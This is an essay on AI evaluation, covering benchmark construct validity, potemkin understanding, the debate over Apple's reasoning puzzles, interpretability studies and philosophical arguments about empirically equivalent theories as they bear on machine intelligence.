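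### What a score can show

Even with fresh questions, a test may measure something other than the ability it is named after. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a spelling test read aloud also measures hearing, so a deaf child who spells perfectly might fail it.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for language models. In their paper, they distinguish the ability a benchmark is meant to measure from its task and its scoring method. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure reasoning in several steps. Its task is school arithmetic problems, and an answer counts as right if it exactly matches the stored one. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve problems like these, but weaker evidence that it can reason in general, and anyone who draws that broader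 conclusion has to justify it.

Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that their benchmark measured the ability in question, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the articles that defined the ability, 47.8% used a definition that other researchers dispute. More than a quarter of all the articles took at least some of their questions from whatever was easily available, which Bean and colleagues point out can bias a test. For example, AIME questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, because contestants can't use calculators, so a good AIME score may not predict how well a model will do with awkward numbers.

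One way to find out what a test measures is to compare it with other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the idea that several tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another more than they agree with tests of something else. The simplest model of this treats each score as the sum of a shared ability and an error particular to the test:

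score of model i on test j = λⱼ × (ability of model i) + error.

The weight λⱼ is how strongly test j reflects the ability. If we scale each score and the ability to a variance of 1, and the errors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their weights. Tests with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If two supposed tests of reasoning are uncorrelated, they aren't measuring the same ability.

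Agreement between tests is harder to interpret, because two tests could agree even if neither measures reasoning. This could happen because larger models tend to do better on almost everything, or because a company that trains a model on one leaked test may well have trained it on others. Researchers therefore also look for tests whose results should differ, and they change the questions.

### Models that define a concept and then misuse it

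Many benchmarks come from human exams. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask why a few exam questions are enough to show that a person understands something. Nobody could test a pupil on every possible haiku. But people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways, such as thinking that the middle line has eight syllables, so a few well-chosen questions can catch those mistakes.

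The argument can be put exactly. Let an interpretation f label each string of text that bears on a concept with 1 if it is a correct use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. Let f* be the correct interpretation, and let H be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set S of questions is a keystone, in the researchers' term, if it is the smallest set for which

f in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S together imply f = f*.

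A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly understands the concept. This inference depends on a limit to the interpretations people might hold, just as Moore's experimenter needs a limit on the number of states before she can stop pressing buttons. A machine might hold an interpretation that no person would, and so answer every keystone question correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

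"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the 224 definitions were correct. The models then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, or edit one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme.

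After models gave a correct definition, their failure rates were 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. The recognition task used yes-or-no questions, and guessing would get half of them right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. The models actually got about 27% of these questions wrong, which is still a lot for systems that had just given the correct definition.

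One objection is that people also recite definitions they can't apply. When the researchers required some correct classifications as well as the definition, the models did only modestly better on further questions. But the researchers didn't give people the same tasks for comparison. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. The examples are convincing, but human scores would have been better evidence that only machines make them.

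A second experiment asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge it. A score of 0 means that a model's judgments always matched its earlier answers, and 1 means that they matched no more often than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, scored 0.03, so a model can do well on this test. But when the researchers had models write new questions, answer them and grade the answers, o3-mini's failure rate was 0.66 and GPT-4o's was 0.46, on the same scale.

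These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have published a rerun on the models of late 2026. A related weakness was still present in July 2026. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to spot definitions that researchers had altered to make them wrong. Every model accepted 69 of the altered definitions. One alteration removed the words "in a primary element" from a definition of a standby part that takes over after a failure, which some people would also accept. It is more telling that models sometimes pointed out the error in a definition in their written reasoning and accepted the definition anyway.

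The potemkin study concerns feasible tests. Its models did well on questions that would satisfy an examiner, but made mistakes on other questions that anyone could ask.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

A test can also be too hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Shojaee and colleagues, at Apple, tested whether models that write out long chains of reasoning were solving problems or matching them to familiar patterns. They used four puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

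The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved the easy puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

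Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test. His strongest point is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the size Apple used for the larger puzzles. Any answer to these puzzles would have counted as a failure, including the correct answer that they can't be solved, so those results don't measure the models' ability. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also notes that the experiments included unsolvable puzzles.

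Lawsen's second point was that long solutions can exceed a model's output limit. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each move takes about 10 tokens, a model limited to 64,000 can write out the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. As he concedes, this doesn't explain the collapse, because most models failed before nine disks, where the solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. He suggests that the models stopped early rather than being cut off. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a repeat of the Hanoi test with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer was cut off, and the paper concludes that running out of tokens wasn't the main reason for failure.

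Small errors also explain part of why models fail at Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more disks. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, its chance of solving the puzzle is p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success if 99.9% of moves are right | Chance of success if 99% of moves are right |
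|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | less than 1 in 10^17 |

A steady solver that slips once in a hundred moves would therefore seem to lose the ability suddenly between five disks and ten. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar model of compounding errors and shows how much faster solutions lengthen in some puzzles than in others. Hanoi with 10 disks takes 1,023 moves, but the checkers puzzle with 10 of each colour takes only 120. To show that failures come from more than occasional slips, a tester would have to find that accuracy per move falls as the puzzle grows. The shrinking amount of reasoning is some evidence of another cause, since slips wouldn't make a model write less.

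Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They almost always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. He takes this to show that they understood the solution. But this program is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model could have memorised it. A better test would be to change the rules, for example by forbidding moves between two of the pegs, and check whether the model adapts the program correctly.

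The Apple results concern models from early 2025 that had to write out every move. Many current models can instead run the programs they write. The results still support part of the original claim, that those models couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure without tools. This is a real weakness, though most people would also make a mistake within a thousand moves.

### Orbits without gravity

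Vafa, one of the potemkin researchers, also tested whether a model can predict something perfectly well without knowing the law behind it. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to say where a planet will be next month. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers tides and falling apples.

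In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (R² above 0.9999). The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet instead of its position. If it had been using forces to predict the orbits, a few examples should have been enough to learn this.

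After the researchers gave the model 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the other forces poorly. They then trained it on many more solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a planet that is light compared with its sun moves in almost the same way whatever its mass. The researchers therefore gave the model the true force at two moments in each test orbit, so that it mainly had to learn how force changes with distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), force does not depend on distance.

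The researchers also ran the search on a simple predictor that had the true masses and positions. The search found Newton's law all five times, so a good result was possible. The comparison slightly favored the simple predictor, though, because the transformer had to work out the masses and positions from a list of coordinates.

A smaller experiment gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions in five solar systems and the force at 10 of the 450 times in each. Their guesses for the force at the other times were mostly poor. All three can state Newton's law, but the instructions didn't say the numbers were forces, so the experiment tested whether the models would recognise the law and could apply it.

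In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the cause to how the first team had set up the model. That team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals treated as separate symbols, so at the start of training the model had no information about which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers, added noise during training to make the predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions the model could see. They used probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to find out what the model was representing.

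With 100 past positions, the probes could read off the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force less well, at about 0.9. With only two, the force came out at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. The reason is easy to see in an approximate formula for the next position. If r₀ is the planet's current position, r₋₁ the one before and Δt the time between them, the next position is

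r₁ ≈ 2r₀ − r₋₁ + a(Δt)²,

where a is the planet's acceleration. The model can see the first two terms, so the acceleration is what it has to work out, and Newton's law says that acceleration is force divided by mass.

Transformers can learn to represent gravitational force when their design pushes them towards it. But the models that saw more positions, and fitted ellipses, predicted the orbits more accurately. Judging the models by their predictions would therefore have favored the ones that relied less on Newton's physics. A model could match every orbit, which is an input-output property, without working out any forces. Training the models further and examining their internals revealed the difference between them.

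### Algorithms and shortcuts inside models

Examining a model's internals can also show that it has an ability that its critics deny. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that they had trained to add on a clock face with 113 hours. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 comes to 2. They used 30% of the possible sums for training and the rest for testing. At first the model got only the training sums right, as a model that had memorised them would. After much more training, it got nearly all the test sums right too.

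The network had learned an algorithm. It turned each number into an angle, as a clock does, and combined the angles with the school formula

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For each possible answer c to the sum a + b, the network calculated cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a fixed multiple of 2π/113. This is largest when c is correct, and the network added the results for several values of w to make the correct answer stand out. The network failed when the researchers removed those values from its calculation, but not when they removed the others. A stored list of sums would not have behaved like that. The work concerned one tiny network, but it disproved the idea that networks trained on examples can only store them.

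Studies of board games gave a more mixed result. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board, and could work out the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. Gilestro cites this and a similar result for chess as evidence against the view that such models only learn which words or moves tend to occur together. Later work suggested that the Othello network kept track of the board with many narrow rules, each for a few squares. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello nearly always chose legal moves. When they trained one to draw the board, it often got pieces wrong, but in ways that left the same moves legal, so it had learned enough about the board for its original task.

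Researchers have found mixtures in large language models too. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, and combining the two gave 95. The model calculated the answer rather than recalling a stored one, though not by the method people learn at school. Anyone who says that a model "really adds" or "only looks as if it adds" would have to decide whether this method counts as adding.

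Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two neural networks that each produce a picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour, so the picture shows its response to every input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by the usual method to copy the first, and the two skulls looked the same.

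The original used much the same internal machinery to draw both halves of the face. Changing some of its connections one at a time opened the mouth wider or made an eye wink, but the picture was still a skull. The copy drew the two sides with separate, tangled machinery, and small changes to it smeared the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy an imposter and say that it doesn't know the skull is symmetric.

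Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a pass on all behavioural tests. Asking for the colour of more points could not have told the networks apart. But the researchers had reason to call the copy an "imposter" only because it failed another test, by not changing in an orderly way. The doubts about Hans, the memorised answers and the orbits also rested on failed tests. It is less clear that the copy's failure shows a lack of knowledge. Picbreeder's visitors had bred the original step by step from earlier pictures, some already symmetric, so it is no surprise that it varies well, whereas the copy had to learn only one picture.

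Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same fault. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but it miscounted chickens, ducks and geese in all three attempts. GPT-4 got both right. The researchers say that GPT-4 may still have separate machinery for different objects, and that training on enough examples may have hidden it. They may be right, but correct answers can't support that suspicion, which will remain a guess until somebody finds the separate machinery inside the model.

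## When two theories fit all possible evidence

Somebody could check a suspicion about separate machinery inside a model by looking inside it, but if "every test" covers all tests of any kind, no further check is possible. Suppose something matches things that have the property in its behaviour, inner workings, history and material, and someone still claims that it lacks the property. That person and an opponent who says it has the property hold theories that predict the same observations in every case. Philosophers call such theories empirically equivalent, and they disagree about what a reasonable person should believe when faced with two of them.

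Rival theories usually fit the same evidence only for a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example that children who play more violent video games are also more aggressive in the playground. The games might make them aggressive, aggressive children might like such games, or bullying might cause both. The evidence doesn't settle which theory is true, a problem called underdetermination, but an experiment could. Cases where no possible evidence could decide between the theories are rarer, and the best examples come from physics.

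### Absolute rest and the ether

Isaac Newton believed that every body has a true velocity through space itself, which is at rest. He also knew that the motions of bodies would not reveal it. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, quotes his remark that bodies in a given space move in the same way among themselves "whether that space is at rest, or moves uniformly forwards". The reason is short. Add the same constant velocity v to everything in the universe, so that a body at position x at time t is now at

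x′ = x + vt.

Adding the same constant velocity v to every body changes no body's acceleration. Newton's second law, F = ma, involves acceleration but not velocity, and gravity depends on the distances between bodies, which also stay the same. So there is a separate Newtonian theory for each value of v. One has the centre of the solar system at rest and another has it moving at 12 kilometres a second, and no observation of moving bodies favours either.

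In the nineteenth century, light seemed to offer a way out. Physicists thought it was a wave in a medium called the ether, which filled all space. The Earth goes round the sun at 30 kilometres a second, so it should usually be moving through the ether, and light should take slightly different times to travel in different directions. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared light that went out and back along two arms at right angles. If each arm has length L, the apparatus moves through the ether at speed v, and c is the speed of light, the round trips take

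along the motion: (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)
across the motion: (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²).

Turning the apparatus should have shifted the pattern of light and dark bands by about 0.4 of a band. Michelson and Morley saw less than a twentieth of that.

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). If we shorten the first arm by that factor, the two times become equal. If moving clocks also run slow by the same factor, they record 2L/c for both trips, whatever the value of v. In its finished form, Lorentz's theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity. But it includes an ether at rest that, according to the theory, no one can detect.

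Einstein began with a magnet and a coil of wire. If the magnet moved and the coil was at rest, physicists said the magnet produced an electric field, which drove a current round the coil. If the coil moved instead, they said there was no electric field and a different force drove the current. A meter would show the same current either way. Einstein objected to asymmetries in the theory that did not appear in the phenomena, and decided that only the relative motion was real.

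Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, contrast this with Galileo's treatment of people below decks who can't tell whether their ship is moving. Galileo thought the ship was either moving or not, even though they couldn't discover which. Einstein treated the two stories about the magnet as descriptions of one situation, much as a theory in French and its German translation are one theory. To do this, he had to give up absolute motion, because if absolute motion exists, at most one of the stories is true.

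According to Aguilar Sandoval, the leading German physicists agreed on special relativity by 1911, but scholars still argue about their reasons. One good reason is that Einstein's theory needs no separate assumption about how motion affects each force. In Lorentz's theory, moving objects shrink, and the ether is undetectable only if every force that holds matter together changes with motion exactly as electric forces do. Lorentz had to assume this, and his followers would have had to assume it again for each new force. Einstein's theory requires all laws of nature to take the same form for every uniformly moving observer, so it already implied how motion would affect the nuclear forces, decades before physicists worked out their laws. Acuña (2013), in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory*, likewise argues that empirical evidence can decide between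 the two theories, even though they make the same predictions.

The philosopher John Norton gives a more general reason. If two theories predict all the same observations and one makes an extra posit, that posit is probably superfluous. Bradley (2019), in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz*, rejects this account of the ether and denies that the two theories are equivalent. Frost-Arnold and Magnus accept the general advice but point out that it is risky. Adding an undetectable dragon in the garage to particle physics gives physicists nothing they need. But if people learnt to detect such dragons in a hundred years, the dragon would turn out not to have been superfluous. Absolute velocity could return too, since David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics requires it. So physicists had good reason to drop absolute rest, but they did not prove that it doesn't exist.

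### An Earth created with the marks of age

The English naturalist Philip Henry Gosse tried to reconcile geology with the Bible in *Omphalos* (1857). He argued that life runs in circles, from hen to egg to hen, so a creator who starts the circle at any point must make something that bears traces of a past it never had. The first trees would have had rings, and Adam would have had a navel (*omphalos* in Greek). Gosse thought the Earth could likewise have appeared a few thousand years ago with fossils already in its rocks.

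No fossil could be evidence against Gosse's claim. Charles Kingsley, a clergyman and novelist whom Gosse had hoped to persuade, replied that he could not believe God had written on the rocks "one enormous and superfluous lie".

Two other objections don't depend on Kingsley's view of God. First, Gosse's method works equally well for any date. Bertrand Russell observed in 1921 that the world might logically have begun five minutes ago, with people who remember a past that never happened. Gosse could not have used the rocks to choose six thousand years over five minutes, and he took his date from scripture. Second, his theory can't predict the next fossil by itself. To say what a quarry will contain, Gosse has to work out what a truly old Earth would have left there and then copy the answer. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, accepts that someone can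 always build a rival that fits the same data as an accepted theory, but sees no reason to think that the data support the rival equally well.

### Universes that their inhabitants can't tell apart

Gosse invented an undetectable difference to protect a belief, but general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies one. The theory represents a possible universe as a spacetime, which consists of all the universe's events, past and future, and their arrangement. Since nothing travels faster than light, an observer can learn only about events from which a signal could have reached her. These events make up her past light cone.

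In 1977 the philosopher David Malament defined what it would take for observers to be unable to identify their own universe. Spacetime A is observationally indistinguishable from spacetime B if, for every event in A, some event in B has a past light cone with exactly the same structure. Wherever and whenever an observer in A lives, everything she can see is also there for somebody in B to see. Malament conjectured that nearly every spacetime has such a counterpart, and Manchak (2009), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, proved it:

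Suppose no single event in a spacetime A has the whole of A in its past. Then there is a spacetime B that has a different overall structure but meets every local condition that A meets, and A is observationally indistinguishable from B.

The opening condition excludes universes that someone could survey completely from one place and time. Such universes all allow a kind of time travel. A local condition depends only on what small regions are like. Einstein's equation for gravity is an example, so it doesn't help to assume that the laws we find here hold everywhere.

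In *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*, Manchak (2025) builds B from infinitely many copies of A. Manchak first lists events in A whose pasts together cover all of A. Some region of A lies outside the first event's past, so Manchak cuts a slit in that region in the first two copies and joins the edges crosswise. A traveller who enters the slit in one copy comes out in the other. Manchak continues down the list, always cutting outside the relevant event's past, and the result is a chain of universes linked by wormholes. Every past light cone in A survives uncut somewhere in the chain, so adding more observers to A wouldn't help distinguish it from B. The relation holds in only one direction, because a traveller in B who went through a wormhole could discover that she wasn't in A.

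Norton (2009), in *The Inductive Significance of Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, compares the observer to an ant on an endless flat sheet of paper. An ant that can survey only the surrounding 10,000 square feet can't tell whether the sheet has been rolled into a cylinder a mile in circumference. But Norton thinks the theorem limits only what observers can deduce. Nobody has seen such a wormhole, so induction gives us reason to expect none, just as it gives us reason to expect energy to stay conserved.

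He admits that this kind of induction is hard to justify. Quantum theory gives the probability that an atom will have decayed after a given time, which reaches 99.9% after ten half-lives, but general relativity gives no probability for one universe over another. The rule that what has always happened will continue to happen is also unreliable. In a universe that ends in a collapse, the rule that another millisecond will follow holds for everyone before the end, but it eventually fails.

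Fano and Cinti (2021), in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene! Against the Observational Indistinguishability of Spacetimes*, object that Manchak's chains are not physically reasonable, and they propose a further condition to exclude them. Manchak answers this kind of objection by arguing that a condition on the whole universe needs a justification, and that by the theorem no observation can supply one. That leaves general arguments about what sort of universe is plausible, which Norton finds hard to justify.

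The tests that general relativity has passed can give a physicist good scientific grounds for thinking that there are facts no observer could ever establish. They don't show which universe she lives in, so she would need some other reason to be certain of that.

A galaxy beyond our reach is a simpler case, and physicists have grounds for a definite answer about it. The universe is expanding at an increasing rate. On current estimates, light that leaves a galaxy today will never reach us if the galaxy is now more than about 17 billion light years away. Many galaxies in the deepest photographs are farther away than that, and astronomers see them by light that left long ago. Astronomers believe that a galaxy still exists after its light can no longer reach us, because well-tested theories imply it. No observation from Earth will ever refute someone who claims that the galaxy ceases to exist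 at that point, but he has to suppose that matter stops obeying the laws it obeys everywhere we can check, at a boundary that happens to be centred on the Earth. The case is less extreme than Manchak's, because creatures living near the galaxy could see it.

### Quine, van Fraassen, and Laudan and Leplin

Some philosophers generalize from such cases and conclude that nobody has reason to believe any theory about things that people can't observe. Tulodziecki sets out their argument in two premises: every theory has an incompatible rival that is empirically equivalent to it, and only empirical evidence can give anyone a reason to believe one rather than the other.

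Support for the first premise came from the physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out in 1906 that scientists never test a theory alone. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, although the theory that light consists of particles implied the opposite. A supporter of the particle theory could have blamed the rotating mirror in Foucault's apparatus, or invented a new force that acts in water. Duhem thought this was logically possible but would have shown a lack of "good sense".

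The American philosopher W. V. Quine took the idea further. He wrote in 1951 that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere in our beliefs, even if that means dismissing an observation as a hallucination. In 1975 he noted that some empirically equivalent rivals are easy to make. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new book contradicts the old one but fits exactly the same observations. Quine counted the two books as one theory in different words. He still believed that our whole theory of the world has rivals that we would see no way to translate into it, but he called this a "vague and modest thesis". The argument about machines may involve a similar difference in wording. If two people agree about every observation of a machine but only one calls it intelligent, they may just be using the word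 differently.

Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), used Newton's absolute velocities as an example and accepted that the evidence cannot settle what they are. On his view, science aims only at theories that are correct about what people can observe. A physicist can accept the theory of electrons and work with it every day while having no opinion on whether electrons exist. He allowed that simplicity and explanatory power are reasons to use a theory, but denied that they are reasons to think it true. Applied to a machine that matches an intelligent being in all observations, his view gives no reason to believe either that the machine has some further property or that it lacks it. Critics ask why he stops at the observable, since believing that a theory is correct about everything observable, including things nobody will ever look at, already goes far beyond the evidence anyone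 has collected.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked both premises in 1991, as the seminar presentation *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination* (Singh, 2022) explains. They argued that nobody can guarantee that two theories will stay equivalent. New instruments change what people can observe, and theories yield predictions only with the help of background assumptions, which also change. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of. About 25 years later, chemists were finding out by splitting starlight with a prism. Even absolute rest could become measurable. The solar system moves at about 370 kilometres a second relative to the faint microwave radiation that fills the sky. Physicists have no good reason to think that this radiation is at absolute rest, but a new theory might give them one, and they would then know the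 solar system's absolute speed.

Laudan and Leplin also denied that equivalent theories must have equal support. A theory can have true consequences that don't support it. Suppose someone thinks that reading scripture brings on puberty, and makes 1,000 boys read it from the age of 7 to 16. They all reach puberty, as his theory implies, but they would have done so anyway. Evidence can also support a claim that doesn't imply it. The theory of continental drift implies that regions of the Earth once had different climates, and that the magnetic alignment of old rocks should differ from what their present position would produce. Finding this magnetic difference would support the theory, and through it the claim about climates.

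Samir Okasha objected that this second argument relies on principles that can't both hold in general. Carl Hempel had shown why in the 1940s:

1. "Grass is green" supports itself.
2. So it supports "Grass is green and the moon is made of cheese", which implies it.
3. So it supports "The moon is made of cheese", which that sentence implies.

The second step passes support from a consequence to a theory, and the third passes it from the theory to another consequence. Laudan and Leplin need both steps, but together they would let any claim support any other. The continents example is much better than the cheese example because drift explains both the climates and the magnetism, while the cheese example only joins two unrelated claims with "and". Indirect support is therefore real, but it requires a theory whose parts are connected.

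Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, think that Laudan and Leplin's reasoning is essentially right but proves less than they claimed. It shows that scientists have tools that may eventually break a tie between theories, not that they will always succeed. If two theories agree on all possible tests, new instruments can't separate them, because "all possible tests" already includes the ones those instruments would allow. But Laudan and Leplin do show how hard it would be to know that two theories agree this completely, since the claim that a machine matches in every possible observation covers observations made with instruments that nobody has invented.

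### Ten tosses and a thousand weighings

Probability theory gives an exact account of when evidence can change a belief. Suppose a conjurer takes a coin from his pocket, and you think the odds are 1 to 4 that it has two heads, which is a probability of 20%. To update the odds after a result, multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the coin has two heads) / P(result if it is ordinary).

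A two-headed coin always lands heads and an ordinary one does so half the time, so each head has a likelihood ratio of 1 / ½ = 2. After ten heads in a row, the odds are

(1/4) × 2¹⁰ = 1,024/4 = 256,

or 256 to 1, a probability of about 99.6%. The tosses have to be independent once we fix which kind of coin it is. Watching a film of one toss ten times would double the odds only once.

Now suppose that you weigh the coin instead, and that two-headed coins weigh exactly the same as ordinary ones. Any reading is equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. After a thousand weighings, the odds are

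(1/4) × 1¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1/4,

the same as at the start. The number of tests makes no difference if none of them can tell the two kinds of coin apart.

The two experiments also affect disagreement differently. Suppose your friend starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of two heads. After ten heads, you are at 256 to 1 and she is at 4,096 to 1, so you are both nearly certain. After a thousand weighings, you disagree as much as you did before. You can settle the matter by turning the coin over. But if every possible observation had a likelihood ratio of 1, statisticians would call the difference non-identifiable, and no observation could settle it.

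The same arithmetic applies to Gosse's theory. Suppose a recent creator could have made the rocks look a thousand different ways, all equally likely, and only one matches how an old Earth would look. The rocks we find then have a probability of 1 in 1,000 under recent creation but are almost certain under an old Earth, so they count heavily against recent creation. Gosse can avoid this by specifying a creator who would make exactly these rocks. The likelihood ratio between his theory and an old Earth is then 1, but his version of recent creation has only a thousandth of the prior probability of recent creation as a whole. Either way, the odds of recent creation relative to an old Earth fall by a factor of about 1,000, unless he has an independent reason to expect old-looking rocks. His argument about circles was meant to provide that reason. It has some force for hens, but it is hard to see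 why it should apply to the bones of extinct animals.

### Gilestro's argument about a hidden essence

Gilestro applies this reasoning to people who concede everything about a machine's performance and still deny that it is really intelligent. Let I mean that a system is functionally intelligent, which for him means that it can achieve goals flexibly in a wide range of new situations. Let B be the evidence from its behaviour and M the evidence about its mechanism. The sceptic adds E, a hidden essence that a system must have to be truly intelligent but that makes no difference to B or M. By the sceptic's own description,

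P(B, M | I and E) = P(B, M | I and not E).

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the evidence doesn't change the sceptic's initial odds that the machine has E. Gilestro concludes that E is non-identifiable, and that the sceptic's verdict is "the inference one was always going to make". He would remove E with Ockham's razor, the rule against supposing more things than one needs, because E explains nothing except that verdict. He doesn't object to E for being invisible, since electrons and dark matter are invisible too, but electrons leave tracks in detectors and dark matter bends light.

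The calculation is correct, and it applies to both sides. If no observation bears on E, the claim that the machine has E is no better supported than the claim that it doesn't. Gilestro avoids this problem by dropping E altogether, for people as well as machines. This step depends on the razor, and the history of absolute rest suggests that the razor is a good guide but not a proof.

The argument also covers only behaviour and mechanism, but evidence about an object's history can settle questions that examining the object can't. If a thief broke into a central bank and printed a banknote on its press, with the proper paper and ink, no laboratory could tell it from a genuine note. It would still be counterfeit because the bank never issued it, and film from a camera in the press room would prove that. Gilestro accepts that a system's history is evidence about it. He imagines a language model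 arriving in an alien space probe with its behaviour and inner workings unchanged, and suspects that many people would then think it more likely to be intelligent. He asks how much weight its history should carry once there is a lot of other evidence.

A sceptic could therefore try to connect E to something observable, such as material or history. Suppose she holds a theory on which only things made of living cells have E. She is 90% confident in it, and thinks that if it is false, a machine is as likely as not to have E. For a machine without cells, she gets

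P(E) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

If she learnt that the machine had living cells inside it after all, she would have to revise that figure. What a system is made of is now evidence about E, so E is identifiable.

The sceptic's case then depends on whether her 90% is justified. For the banknote, the connection to history is part of what "genuine" means, and for the distant galaxy, the connection comes from physics that astronomers have tested on galaxies they can see. The sceptic can't test her theory by finding things with E and checking whether they have cells, because E can't be detected on its own. She needs indirect support, like the support that magnetic rocks give to claims about ancient climates. Adding "and only cells have E" to a well-tested theory of cells isn't enough, because the evidence for that theory doesn't support the added claim, just as the greenness of grass isn't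 evidence about the moon. Her theory has to use E to explain something that people can observe. Searle's appeal to the brain's biological powers might have become such a theory if he had identified those powers.

If the sceptic found a theory like that, E would have observable consequences and would no longer be the essence that Gilestro described. His argument therefore works against an essence that makes no difference to anything, but not against a property that shows up only in a system's material or its past, if there is good evidence for that connection.

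### Whether belief on prior probability alone is faith

A sceptic with no such theory still has her prior odds. By Popper's criterion, her claim is outside science, though it might be true. Frost-Arnold and Magnus call believing one of two tied theories on faith "fideism". So it may seem that anyone who relies on prior probability alone is relying on faith.

Everybody relies on prior probability to reject Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago. If the hypothesis specifies every memory, fossil and other trace of the past, anything you observe will be equally probable whether the hypothesis or the ordinary past is true. You are still right to believe that you had a childhood. The hypothesis has to stipulate separately each thing that a real past would explain, so its prior probability is tiny, as Gosse's was. Van Fraassen would say that such considerations make a theory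 convenient but don't make it likely. Tulodziecki thinks that they sometimes do give a reason for belief, but that they seldom settle a serious scientific dispute, because each competing theory, unlike the five-minute hypothesis, usually has some of these advantages.

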